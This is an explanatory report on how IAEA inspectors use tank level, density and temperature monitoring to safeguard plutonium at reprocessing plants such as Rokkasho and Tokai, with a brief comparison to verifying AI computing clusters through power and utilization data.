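# Solution monitoring in nuclear reprocessing plants, and whether power and utilization data could do the same for AI clusters

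## What is solution monitoring, and why do reprocessing plants need it?

Solution monitoring is the near-continuous measurement of liquid level, density and temperature in the process tanks of a nuclear reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, use the readings to track solution from tank to tank and to test whether the plant runs as its operator says it does. Their largest use of solution monitoring is at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

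Rokkasho has waited a long time for commercial operation, but its monitoring equipment is already in place, and the IAEA measured the equipment's accuracy during the plant's commissioning tests. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected construction to finish in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and expected no plutonium from the plant that year. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, planned to reprocess 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 400 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). None of these dates is firm, and in July 2026 the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant is located, was asking for a more achievable new schedule, as reported in Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

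### From fuel rods to plutonium nitrate

Reactor fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets inside long metal tubes. After a few years in a reactor, roughly 1% of the heavy metal in the pellets has turned into plutonium. To extract it, the operator first shears the fuel into short pieces and drops them into a dissolver of hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the pellets but not the chopped-up tubes, called hulls, which are removed as waste. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012), in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, modelled a dissolver of this type that takes 765 minutes, or nearly 13 hours, to dissolve 99.9% of the fuel at about 95 °C.

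After filtering, the liquid goes to the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of how much plutonium has arrived. Until then, the recorded amount comes from a calculation of how much the reactor should have produced.

The next step is solvent extraction. The acid solution mixes with an organic solvent in tall pulsed columns, and the solvent picks up the uranium and plutonium, leaving most of the highly radioactive waste in the acid. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium, producing plutonium nitrate dissolved in acid. An evaporator concentrates this solution, which is then measured in a second accountability tank. A conversion plant next door turns it into a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide for new fuel.

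Between all these steps, tanks collect liquid, feed it to the next stage, or hold a batch until that stage is free. Inspectors at an ordinary power reactor can count fuel assemblies and read their serial numbers, but the middle of a reprocessing plant has no such items to count, because the plutonium is dissolved in liquid inside heavily shielded cells. There is also a lot of it. The model plant of Burr and colleagues has a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year, a little more than Rokkasho, and handles 53 kg of plutonium every working day.

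### What inspectors are looking for

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material. An operator declares what material it holds or what work it is doing, the state passes this declaration to the IAEA, and inspectors check it. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces this arrangement back to the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969.

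The main worry is diversion, which means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use for weapons or unknown purposes. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. A state could take that amount at once (abrupt diversion) or in many small portions over the accounting period (protracted diversion), and inspectors have to consider both.

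They also have to raise the alarm before a bomb is built, so the agency bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal weapon parts. The glossary's estimate is one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel and one to three weeks for plutonium nitrate. Reprocessing therefore does most of the slow work of making a bomb, openly and as a legitimate activity, which is why these plants get so much attention relative to their number.

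The classical way to check for diversion is bookkeeping. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, each with boundaries at which it can measure everything that goes in or out. Every so often, traditionally once a year, it also measures everything inside. It can then work out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 320 kg. The MUF is 40 kg, so the accounts show five bombs' worth of plutonium missing.

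A nonzero MUF probably doesn't mean that plutonium has gone missing. Each of those four figures is a sum of measurements, and the measurement errors don't fully cancel. Even when nothing has been diverted, the MUF is hardly ever zero, and it can be negative, which would imply that the plant had gained plutonium. Operators, states and the IAEA therefore compare the MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance. A MUF well outside the expected scatter needs an explanation, but at a big plant that scatter becomes wide enough to be a problem.

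### Why the books cannot settle it

A plant of Rokkasho's size, reprocessing 800 tonnes of fuel a year at about 1% plutonium, would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium annually. If σ for the annual balance were 1% of that amount, it would be 80 kg.

The inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they will tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning one false alarm in twenty honest years, they should set the threshold at about 1.65σ, or 132 kg. Now suppose that someone really is taking plutonium. The measured MUF will scatter around the true loss, so a loss of exactly 132 kg would trip the alarm only half the time. To raise the detection probability to 95%, the true loss has to lie another 1.65σ above the threshold. The total is about 3.3σ:

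3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 260 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. The 40 kg MUF in the earlier example is only half a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a MUF at least that large in about three out of ten years in which nothing was diverted.

If a state took exactly 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. For practical purposes, the test cannot detect the amount it is meant to find.

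The inputs are open to question. The operator's own plan implies a plutonium content nearer 0.8%, since it expects 3.2 tonnes from 400 tonnes of fuel, and this would lower the detectable loss to about 210 kg. The 1% error is a round number, and careful measurement can do much better. *Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring*, a report on what tank readings could add to IAEA checks, starts from an annual balance with a σ of about 17 kg. Under the same alarm rule, the detectable loss is then about 56 kg, or seven significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability would require a σ of about 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of a year's throughput in the illustrative plant. That is hard to achieve when the balance has to include liquid in pipes, columns and evaporators that nobody can measure directly.

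Near-real-time accountancy, which means closing the balance every few days or weeks, mainly helps inspectors notice a sudden loss sooner. It is still hard to detect someone who diverts a little material at a time. *Simulation and Analysis of Plutonium Reprocessing Plant Data*, by Burr, Coulter and Wangen, gives this difficulty as the reason the IAEA was considering tank data as a supplement to the accounts.

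According to Ehinger and Johnson, the people who designed the safeguards for Rokkasho had "always recognized" that the available measurements were too insensitive to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant, or the plant's misuse. An international forum of more than 50 specialists had worked through the problem between 1988 and 1992. The IAEA responded by keeping the accounts and adding a programme of other measures to give assurance of "Operations as Declared". Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, call process monitoring the "center piece" of the resulting approach.

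Inspectors use a material balance to check whether the right amount of plutonium is there at the end of an accounting period. The added measures help them confirm "operations as declared", meaning that the plant has been doing what its operator said, which can be easier to check. To get plutonium out of a sealed cell, somebody has to open a valve, run a pump, fill a vessel that should be empty or change the chemistry of a process step. Any of these actions might show up in the instrument readings, even if the amount of plutonium involved would be too small to notice in the annual accounts.

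A continuous record also makes it harder for an operator to lie. The IAEA glossary lists overstated shipments and false operating data as concealment methods. An operator who invented a transfer on paper would also have to fake matching changes in the readings from the shipping and receiving tanks.

### One set of readings, two uses

*Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring* defines solution monitoring broadly, as tracking level, density and temperature in every tank that contains "or could contain" a safeguards-significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors also want readings from tanks that should be empty, because those are a natural place to hide material. Solution monitoring is one branch of process monitoring, which also includes cameras, radiation detectors, flow meters and anything else that shows what a plant is doing.

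The first use of the readings is to support the accounts. Level and density give the volume of solution in a tank, which the operator needs to draw up its inventory. Rokkasho's sampling system can draw from only a few vessels at once, so inspectors cannot check the whole inventory at a single moment. The readings help them tell whether a tank they sampled earlier still holds the same liquid. A long run of data also shows how large the measurement errors are. Every calculation in the previous section depends on σ, and underestimating it makes the test misleading.

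According to *Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring*, this could reduce σ for the year's balance from about 17 kg to about 4 kg under certain assumptions. With the alarm rule above, the chance of catching an 8 kg loss would then rise from roughly 12% to 64%, which is still short of 95%. The report cautions that a reduction this large will not always be possible.

The instruments are also inherently limited because, as Johnson and Ehinger point out, volume and density do not give the concentration of plutonium. A thousand litres of solution might contain a lot of plutonium or almost none. Tank readings can make the accounts more accurate, but a laboratory still has to analyse a sample to find out how much plutonium is in the solution.

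The second use is to watch operations rather than measure how much material is present. Inspectors look for a repeating pattern in which a tank fills, stands while the operator mixes and samples the solution, then empties into the next tank. If the level drops when no transfer is due, or one tank sends out more than the next takes in, inspectors have a reason to ask why.

This lets inspectors compare each event with its immediate surroundings instead of with a whole year's flow. In a tank holding 2,000 litres at 50 g of plutonium per litre (again, illustrative figures), eight kilograms of plutonium is 160 litres of solution. That is 8% of the tank's contents, compared with one part in a thousand of the annual balance, and a single withdrawal of that size would be hard to miss. Monitoring makes quick diversion riskier, but a diverter could still take half a litre a day for most of a year,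 and each withdrawal would be tiny even by the standards of one tank.

Operations can also go wrong in ways that don't show up as a missing volume. Burr and colleagues considered how an operator could deliberately run the dissolver badly, so that some fuel stayed in the hulls and left with the waste. In their model, acid slightly weaker than normal (5.5 instead of 6 moles per litre) and a temperature about one degree lower cut the share of fuel dissolved from 99.9% to 99.5%. At 53 kg of plutonium a day, the extra 0.4% left undissolved would add up to a significant quantity in about 38 working days.

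This plutonium would never reach the input accountability tank, so it would be gone before the first accurate measurement in the plant. Inspectors at Rokkasho have neutron counters on the hulls, but those give only a rough estimate. Density in the dissolver offers another clue, since a batch that has not fully dissolved has a slightly lower density than it should. But if the operator spread the 8 kg over 90 days, the inspectors would need to measure density to better than 0.04% to follow the loss.

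Watching operations is valuable, but the value is hard to quantify. An annual balance comes with a detection probability that anyone can recompute. A year of tank data in which nothing looked odd is also reassuring, but how reassuring depends on which diversions the inspectors thought of, how closely they looked, and how often harmless events set off the same alarms. Burr and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had developed a good quantitative measure of what process monitoring adds to safeguards, and they had set up their project largely to find one.

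People who design checks on AI computing are interested in this kind of continuous measurement because they face a similar gap. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without learning what work the chips were doing. Power draw and utilization can be measured around the clock, and the designers hope inspectors could compare those readings with an operator's declaration, much as they compare tank levels with a declared transfer.

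## How are level, density and volume measured in a tank nobody can approach?

Once a reprocessing plant has started on spent fuel, its main tanks are too radioactive to approach. A gauge with moving parts or electronics inside the tank would eventually break, and nobody could repair it. Designers therefore put little more in the tank than a few open steel tubes and a temperature probe. Air flows down the tubes and bubbles out through the liquid, and a gauge in an ordinary room measures the air pressure.

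By 1990, operators had used the method in highly radioactive tanks for over forty years and routinely measured volumes to better than 0.1%, according to Suda's *Bubbler-Probe Manometry in Nuclear Process Tank Measurements* (1990). Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Grassi, in *Monitoring of the interface movement of a bubbling dip tube* (2004), attribute its popularity to its fine resolution and to tubes that are robust and easy to maintain.

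*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) gives the fullest account of the method in daily use. It covers more than fifteen years of measurements on one tank at Tokai, an older Japanese site. The tank receives plutonium nitrate from the reprocessing plant next door. It stands in a basement cell, and its pressure gauges are on the second floor, about 11 m higher.

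### From air pressure to kilograms

Engineers call the tubes dip tubes. Without airflow, liquid would rise to the same height inside each tube as outside. Compressed air pushes that liquid down until the tube is empty and a bubble escapes from the tip. At that point the air pressure at the tip equals the pressure of the liquid above it. Pumping in more air makes more bubbles but doesn't raise the pressure. At Tokai the air flows at only 6 to 7 litres an hour, or roughly one bubble a second.

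The pressure at the tip depends on the height of the liquid, H, and its density, ρ:

P = g × ρ × H

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². One such pressure is not enough, because a tall column of light liquid and a short column of heavy liquid can press equally hard. A tank therefore normally has three tubes. The deep tube ends just above the bottom, and the shallow tube ends a known distance higher. The last one ends above the liquid, in the vapour space, and supplies the pressure on the liquid's surface. Ventilation at Tokai keeps that pressure about 500 Pa below the pressure in the gauge room. Ignoring a difference of that size would shift the calculated level by about 4 cm in a solution of 1,300 kg per cubic metre.

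The calculation has four steps. P₁ is the pressure in the deep tube, P₂ the pressure in the shallow tube and P₀ the pressure in the vapour space. S is the vertical distance between the tips of the two tubes.

1. Density: ρ = (P₁ − P₂) / (g × S)
2. Level above the deep tip: H = (P₁ − P₀) / (g × ρ)
3. Volume: read off a calibration curve that gives the litres in the tank at each level
4. Mass of solution: density × volume

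Suppose a tank has straight walls, a cross-section of 2 square metres and tips 0.25 m apart, and that P₁ − P₂ is 3,188 Pa and P₁ − P₀ is 19,130 Pa. The density is 3,188 / (9.81 × 0.25), or 1,300 kg per cubic metre. The level is 19,130 / (9.81 × 1,300), or 1.50 m. The tank therefore holds 3,000 litres, which weigh 3,900 kg, not counting the small amount of liquid below the deep tip.

Step 1 stops working when the liquid falls below the shallow tip, because P₂ is then just the vapour pressure. The Tokai system detects this when the two pressure differences become equal, and then uses the last density it stored. For the bottom 25 cm of the invented tank, the level calculation therefore assumes that the liquid's density has not changed.

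### What an error of 0.05% amounts to

Ehinger and Johnson report that the instruments on the 12 most important vessels at Rokkasho achieved a volume uncertainty of ±0.05% during commissioning. The uncertainty in litres depends on the tank.

An input tank holds a lot of dilute solution. If it holds 20,000 litres at 2.5 g of plutonium per litre (illustrative figures), 0.05% of the volume is 10 litres, which contains 25 g of plutonium. The Tokai tank, at the other end of the process, has a nominal volume of 300 litres and normally receives 55 kg of plutonium at a time, so a full tank has about 183 g per litre. There, 0.05% is only 0.15 litres, but it contains about 28 g of plutonium. The two errors involve similar amounts of plutonium, despite a nearly seventyfold difference in volume, because each tank holds roughly 50 kg of it.

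An error of 25 g in one batch is small compared with the significant quantity of 8 kg, but the total over a year depends on whether the error repeats. A plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would fill that input tank 160 times. Random errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3 kg. If the instruments misread every batch by 0.05% in the same direction, the total would be 4 kg, which alone exceeds the 2.4 kg standard deviation needed for the whole annual balance. The most likely source of an unnoticed repeated error is the calibration curve, because every later volume measurement depends on it.

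### Calibrating with weighed water

The operator finds the curve by pouring known amounts of liquid into the tank and recording the pressures after each addition. The container that delivers the liquid, called a prover, either stands on a scale or has a precisely known volume. ISO's *Nuclear fuel technology* (2007), an international standard for calibrating such tanks, recommends at least 50 additions per run, and equipment fast enough to finish the run in about 12 hours. The standard rules out calculating the curve from drawings as too inaccurate for safeguards, since tanks contain pipes and other fittings and their cross-section changes with height.

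Staff at Tokai calibrated their tank in 1982, before any plutonium had entered it, with inspectors present. The operator and inspectors first looked through a hole in the top to check that the tank was empty. The staff had set out about 350 litres of purified water the day before so that its temperature could settle. They wetted the feed line so that it would not hold back any of the first addition. Then they weighed the supply pot, pumped a little water into the tank, weighed the pot again, waited for the last drops to roll down the sloping bottom, and read the pressures.

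Before each weighing they also unplugged the pump's cable and hose, because the pull of a hanging cable would have changed the scale's reading. They filled the tank in this way three times. The resulting curve, a set of polynomials that each cover one stretch of the tank's height, fitted the data to within 0.15 litres everywhere and 0.04 litres at the normal working level.

The same exercise measures the distance between the tips. The density of pure water is known very accurately, so the formula for density can be turned round:

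S = (P₁ − P₂) / (g × ρ of water)

At Tokai this pressure difference was only about 2,000 Pa, so an error of 2 Pa would cause a 0.1% error in the spacing and in every density later calculated from it. Hosoma identifies this reading as the limiting factor in the whole system's accuracy.

The IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 of Rokkasho's hundreds of vessels were relevant to safeguards, and it adjusted its effort to their importance. For the less important vessels, it fitted its own equations to the operator's calibration data. For the more important ones, inspectors watched at least one filling run and recorded the data independently. They fully inspected three runs for the most important vessels. Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive". The compromise seems reasonable, but the IAEA's curves for the less important vessels are only as good as the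 operator's data.

Recalibrating a tank later is much harder. In many cases the teams at Rokkasho had set up their provers inside the cells, beside the tanks, and those cells are sealed during operation. Later calibrations have to add liquid from the accessible aisles, through pipes that the original calibration may not have used. Liquid left behind in a different pipe would look like an error in the calibration curve. Ehinger and Johnson recommend installing permanent calibration equipment from the start, so that the first and later calibrations are done under the same conditions.

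Pure water is also a problem once a tank has held plutonium, because plutonium can form polymers when there is too little acid, so the Tokai staff recalibrated with dilute nitric acid instead, nearly every year. They could not be certain the tank was completely clean, and each recalibration interrupted the process and left a lot of liquid waste. The results showed a drift of only about 0.05%, which is less than the uncertainty of the test. Hosoma tentatively suggests that the solution had corroded 10 to 30 micrometres of metal from the walls, making the tank slightly wider. Hosoma thinks recalibrating about once every five years would be enough.

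### Why the density reading matters most

ISO considers a gauge suitable for safeguards if it can resolve pressure differences of 1 to 2 Pa, where 2 Pa is the pressure exerted by a fifth of a millimetre of water.

In the invented tank, an error of 2 Pa in the larger pressure difference, P₁ − P₀, changes the calculated volume by 0.3 litres. The same error in the smaller difference, P₁ − P₂, changes the calculated density by 0.06%. The level is calculated from the density, so it changes by 0.06% in the opposite direction, and the volume is wrong by almost 2 litres.

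Errors in density and level are therefore correlated: when the density comes out too high, the level comes out too low. Multiplying them to get the mass makes the error disappear. For a tank with straight walls and cross-section A, the mass above the deep tip is simply

M = A × (P₁ − P₀) / g

which does not contain the density reading at all. A 2 Pa error in each pressure difference leaves the mass uncertain by about 0.01%. Someone who treated density and volume as independent measurements would put it at about 0.09%, far too high. Mass is thus the steadier quantity to watch, although an inspector looking for the wrong liquid in a tank still needs the density.

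Gauge specifications need some care for the same reason. *Development and Installation of Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) at TRP* (Satoh, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2001) describes a system that monitors tanks in the Tokai reprocessing plant with gauges accurate to ±0.02% of their full range, or ±7 Pa. An error of 7 Pa is 0.2% of a density reading of 3,188 Pa, enough to put the volume of the invented tank out by 6 or 7 litres.

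The neighbouring conversion facility kept its gauges within about 2 Pa by standing them in a water bath held to within 1 °C and using automatic valves to disconnect them from the tank so their zero point could be reset. Each month, staff also tested the gauges against pressures generated by precisely known weights on a piston.

### Heat, air and stirring

Even a perfect gauge would give a slightly wrong answer without corrections. Hosoma estimated the main biases for the Tokai tank under typical conditions:

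| Source of bias | Size | Effect if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Solution 6 °C warmer or cooler in the tank than in the laboratory analysis | 0.42% | Either direction |
| 11 m of air between tank and gauge | 0.13% | Result too low |
| Tank 16 °C warmer than at calibration | 0.08% | Result too low |
| Bubbles forming differently in plutonium solution than in water | 0.05% | Result too high |

The first correction is for temperature, because plutonium nitrate solution expands by about 0.07% per degree. The laboratory reports grams of plutonium per litre at one temperature, but the solution in the tank is at another, so staff correct the figure by comparing the densities at the two temperatures. Alternatively, the laboratory can report plutonium per kilogram of solution, which needs no such correction because heating does not change the mass. The tank also widens slightly as it warms, so a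 given volume of liquid stands lower than it did when the staff drew up the calibration curve.

The air in the deep tube is under more pressure than the air in the vapour tube, so it is slightly denser. An eleven-metre column of it therefore weighs slightly more, and the gauge upstairs reads slightly less than the true pressure difference at the bottom. This is easy to correct. Bubbles also affect the reading, because each one needs some extra pressure to swell and break away. Calibrating with water corrects for most of this, but plutonium solution needs about 8 Pa more than water. At Tokai, that 8 Pa difference happened to cancel over half of the error from the expanding tank.

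Friction in the tubes has little effect at such a slow flow, about 0.001% at Tokai. The flow still has to stay constant, because friction and bubbling both depend on it. Rokkasho has extra instruments to check the air flow on its input and output accountability tanks. The pressure also fluctuates by about 50 Pa in water as each bubble grows and escapes. To smooth this out, the Tokai engineers fitted a hypodermic-type needle and a one-litre air chamber to the line. Averaging over 5 to 15 seconds then reduced the remaining fluctuation to about 1 Pa.

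Stirring is more awkward because the operator cannot just leave it off. Radiation from the plutonium releases hydrogen in the solution, and slow stirring helps disperse it. But liquid moving past the shallow tip makes bubbles break away slightly early, which lowers P₂ and raised the density reading at Tokai by around 5 Pa. In the invented tank, the same shift would lower the calculated volume by nearly 5 litres until the stirring stopped. Hosoma's recordings show such steps in volume and density, with almost no change in mass. The operator stops the stirring before taking an accurate measurement.

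The liquid also has to be well mixed beforehand, because the formula applies the density measured between two tips to the whole column. If heavier solution has settled at the bottom, the result will be wrong. The density part of ISO's *Nuclear fuel technology* (2008) accepts the method only for clear, uniform liquids with an even temperature. In *A Safeguards Verification Technique for Solution Homogeneity and Volume Measurements*, Franssen and Suda proposed putting tubes and temperature probes at several heights in new tanks so that inspectors could see whether mixing had finished.

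### Blocked tubes

Solids tend to build up just inside a tube, a little above the tip, where the liquid surface moves up and down. Moistening the air beforehand slows this but doesn't prevent it. As the opening narrows, the air needs extra pressure to get through, which the gauge can't distinguish from the weight of the liquid. The effect accelerates because halving the hole's diameter multiplies the pressure loss by sixteen.

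The effect of a partial blockage depends on which tube is blocked. Suppose a blockage adds 100 Pa to the pressure reading in the invented tank. In the shallow tube, it lowers the calculated density by about 3% and raises the calculated volume by 97 litres, while the calculated mass stays the same. In the deep tube, it raises the calculated density by about 3%, lowers the volume by 76 litres and raises the mass by 20 kg. A real withdrawal would lower the volume and mass together and leave the density unchanged. An inspector with all the readings can therefore tell a blockage from a loss, but might not be able to from volume alone.

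Blockages at Tokai were also recognizable by their timing, since they usually developed over several hours, with the pressure fluctuating more and more. The operators cleared them with bursts of nitric acid and compressed air, but they tended to come back. Smaller deposits probably went unnoticed. Hosoma compared 49 densities measured in the tank with laboratory results and found an average difference of only 0.5 kg per cubic metre, but a scatter of 2 kg, or 0.14%. The scatter was larger than the known errors could explain, and Hosoma suspects that bits of solid form at the tips and then drop off. ISO considers a standard deviation of about 0.01% achievable for density with the best equipment and careful technique. Part of the gap comes from the laboratory's own errors, but working plants clearly do not reach the ISO figure.

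Hosoma estimates the overall volume uncertainty at Tokai, including the effects of wear, at 0.074% for systematic errors and 0.13% for random ones (one standard deviation). These figures were about half of what international guidelines then assumed, but larger than Rokkasho's 0.05%. The comparison with Rokkasho is loose because the tanks and instruments differ. Rokkasho's figure also comes from new equipment and probably will not hold after years of corrosion and deposits.

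### The sheaths in Rokkasho's input tank

All of these corrections assume that the air leaves the tube at its tip. In Rokkasho's input accountability tank, it didn't.

The Japanese side took unusual care over this tank, building an exact copy at a demonstration facility before constructing the real one. The tank as installed had sheaths around its dip tubes to hold them steady while the solution was being mixed. Cold commissioning, the tests a plant goes through before it receives spent fuel, showed that air from the tubes was collecting under the sheaths and causing the gauges to give false pressures.

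Ehinger and Johnson do not say how large the error was. A pocket of trapped air presumably changes the depth at which the air meets the liquid. In the invented tank, one centimetre of depth is 20 litres, or 0.7% of the contents, which is more than ten times the uncertainty that Rokkasho's instruments later achieved. A more precise gauge would not have helped, because the pressure itself was wrong.

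The IAEA asked for a design change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of money and time. Workers could still reach the tank then, but they could not have gone in a few years later, when spent fuel was going through the plant.

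## What is installed at Rokkasho, and which earlier systems shaped it?

The IAEA could demand a change to Rokkasho's input tank because it had been working on the plant since 1987, long before any spent fuel arrived. It had no such lead time at West Valley, Karlsruhe and Tokai, where it learned to inspect reprocessing, so its inspectors had to use instruments that others had chosen or fit new ones into a finished plant.

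### Reading over the operator's shoulder

West Valley was a commercial plant, and its customers had a financial interest in how much uranium and plutonium they got back from their fuel. Utilities sent agents to watch the important measurements and record the readings themselves. The US government had offered to let the IAEA follow the fuel of two reactors from manufacture to reprocessing. Ehinger and Johnson describe how, when that fuel reached West Valley in 1969, the agency's inspectors worked much like the utilities' agents. The inspectors stayed nearby while the plant processed each lot and came in whenever the operator was about to make an important measurement.

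The plant measured volumes with water manometers, in which the air pressure from a tank holds up a column of water. For the invented 3,000-litre tank in the previous section, the level column would be 1.95 m high and the density column only about 32 cm. Misreading the density column by a millimetre would cause an error of 0.3% in the density and about 9 litres in the volume.

A bigger weakness was that the instruments belonged to the operator. If a manometer was wrong, by accident or on purpose, the inspectors' record was wrong too. The inspectors also saw the tanks only when they came in, and learned little about the hours in between. Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson from West Valley is that inspectors needed more measurements of their own, which took many years to get.

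The IAEA first tried solution monitoring at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. Pen recorders there charted the tank readings on paper, and inspectors copied down the events for 25 tanks by hand. Inspectors sometimes used these notes to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had declared. The IAEA had no technical proof that the operator had not tampered with the recorders. But hiding a transfer would have been laborious, because the operator would have had to falsify several charts by hand and keep them consistent.

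Karlsruhe was also small enough for inspectors to learn their way around, and they could tell what the plant was doing by glancing at the pen traces. Ehinger and Johnson consider it more transparent than modern plants, where inspectors have to search databases instead.

The plant produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year. With the 1% error and the alarm rule from the first section, its annual accounts could have revealed a loss of about 10 kg, not much more than one significant quantity. The same calculation gives about 33 kg for Tokai, which could process roughly 100 tonnes of fuel a year, and 260 kg for Rokkasho. Inspectors at the larger plants therefore needed the tank readings more, and were less able to copy them by hand.

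### Three attempts at Tokai

Tokai began operating in 1978. The IAEA's *Tastex* (1982) describes a programme the United States organised there to develop new inspection methods. One outcome was a switch from water manometers to much more accurate electronic gauges. Another was a computerised system, built between 1978 and 1981, for monitoring the area that handled plutonium.

That first system recorded valve movements along with other signals. Satoh and colleagues report that it produced too much data to be practical for inspections. It also revealed more of the operator's know-how than the inspectors needed to see.

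From 1982 the developers kept only level, density and temperature data, mainly for the tanks that stored the plutonium product. A valve that opens at the wrong time is direct evidence that somebody has opened a route for solution, and without valve data inspectors could see only the result in the tank readings. But they could handle the smaller set of data, and it revealed less about how the operator ran the plant.

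The second system ran as a demonstration until 1998, by which time its hardware was getting old. It never became working inspection equipment because the IAEA had not authenticated it, and so had no assurance that the readings were genuine. After about twenty years of work on computerised tank monitoring, Tokai still had no system that inspectors could formally rely on.

Engineers began designing a third system in 1995, this time with authentication built in, and installed it over about five months in 1999. It added monitoring of the input accountability tank, according to *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency*, an account by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) of its work at the plant. The system also covered the output accountability tank, seven storage tanks and a small pot used for sampling. Together, the storage tanks could hold up to 1,000 kg of plutonium, or 125 significant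 quantities.

Eight precision gauges took most of the measurements. To need fewer gauges and less calibration, the engineers added switches that connected one gauge to three or four storage tanks in turn. The system averaged at least five seconds of readings from each tank before moving on, so a round of four tanks took at least 20 seconds. The two accountability tanks had no such switches, so they could be read more continuously.

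Three of the storage tanks had no instruments for density or temperature. The system recorded only the level in these tanks, so a higher reading could mean either more liquid or denser liquid.

The computer stored a total of 22 level, density and temperature values every 30 seconds, or more than 63,000 a day. Inspectors could view the latest values from an office outside the radiation-controlled area. Satoh and colleagues expected this to make many of the inspectors' level checks inside the plant unnecessary and, for some kinds of inspection, the visit itself.

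Methods for interpreting the data took longer to develop. In 2001 the developers were still planning a system to detect improper movements of plutonium from the storage tanks. Ehinger and Johnson say that much of the early evaluation at Tokai relied on fairly basic graphs, which inspectors interpreted from experience.

Ehinger and Johnson also call it "nearly impossible" to install data lines in a plant that already exists. Tokai's original instruments could not connect to a computer, so engineers had to fit new ones as the technology became available. Tokai has since closed. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency decided in 2014 to scrap it because the stricter safety rules after the Fukushima disaster were too difficult to meet.

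### Choosing which vessels to watch

The IAEA had learned at Tokai to get involved early, and at Rokkasho it could plan its monitoring before the plant was built. It received preliminary designs very early, set up a project office in 1991 and eventually had a team of around 35 people. But at first the agency could not say what equipment it would need, and once it could, the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult. Most of the monitoring systems were installed with few or no authentication features, and the IAEA later refitted equipment to add them, which was expensive.

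Kikuchi and Masuda explain in *A consideration about Solution Monitoring application* that the case for solution monitoring at Rokkasho rested largely on doubts that near-real-time accountancy could detect a slow loss. The IAEA identified nearly 100 vessels as relevant to safeguards but did not install its own instruments on all of them. The international forum that advised on Rokkasho had preferred that inspectors have independent equipment, but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes force them to use the operator's.

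As a compromise, the 12 most important vessels, called SMMS-1, have independent gauges. For about 80 others, called SMMS-2, inspectors receive signals from the operator's instruments. SMMS stands for "solution measurement and monitoring system", which was already the name of the 1999 equipment at Tokai.

### From the tank to the inspectors' office

When the operator starts to empty the input accountability tank, which belongs to SMMS-1, the pressure in the deep dip tube falls with the solution level. An air line carries that pressure to a high-accuracy gauge. A programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) reads the gauge and sends the value to a PC in one of the IAEA's local cabinets.

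The PC checks the condition of the equipment and stores the data temporarily, so a brief break in the connection should not cause a gap. It then sends the authenticated data to the inspectors' central computer. There, the Solution Monitoring Software (SMS) calculates the volume and looks for departures from the tank's normal pattern.

Even SMMS-1 depends partly on the operator's equipment. The IAEA owns the gauges, but they connect to the operator's dip tubes, as Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues (2014) explain in *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*. A blocked tube would give the IAEA and the operator the same wrong pressure reading, so comparing their readings would not expose the fault. Inspectors would have to notice an odd change in density and volume or, on the two accountability tanks, in airflow.

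SMMS-1 has one more gauge on the evaporator that concentrates the plutonium. It measures the absolute pressure (pressure relative to a vacuum) in the vapour space.

In an SMMS-2 tank, the operator's own gauge, usually an ordinary industrial model, turns the pressure into a signal. The wiring splits this signal, sending one copy to the operator and another to the inspectors' cabinet in the same building. The inspectors' copy then goes to the same central computer as the SMMS-1 data.

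Splitting signals lets inspectors monitor many more vessels than they could equip with their own instruments. But they have to accept the accuracy of the operator's gauges, and they need some assurance that nobody has altered a signal before it reaches them. The ±0.05% volume uncertainty from commissioning applies only to the 12 vessels of SMMS-1.

SMMS-2 also includes temperature sensors, and neutron detectors on the solvent-extraction equipment. Dip tubes work best in a still, uniform liquid, but the acid and solvent in a pulsed column constantly mix and separate. Plutonium and some other heavy elements in spent fuel emit neutrons, and many of those neutrons pass through steel, so a detector outside the column can respond to a change in its contents. Working out how much plutonium the columns hold requires a separate calculation, and the operator built a scale-model extraction facility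 to develop one.

The central computer system had to combine the instrument readings with the operator's declarations and laboratory results. Ehinger and Johnson say that the IAEA started work on it "much too late", which led to costly changes in the format of the declarations and in the procedures for sending data.

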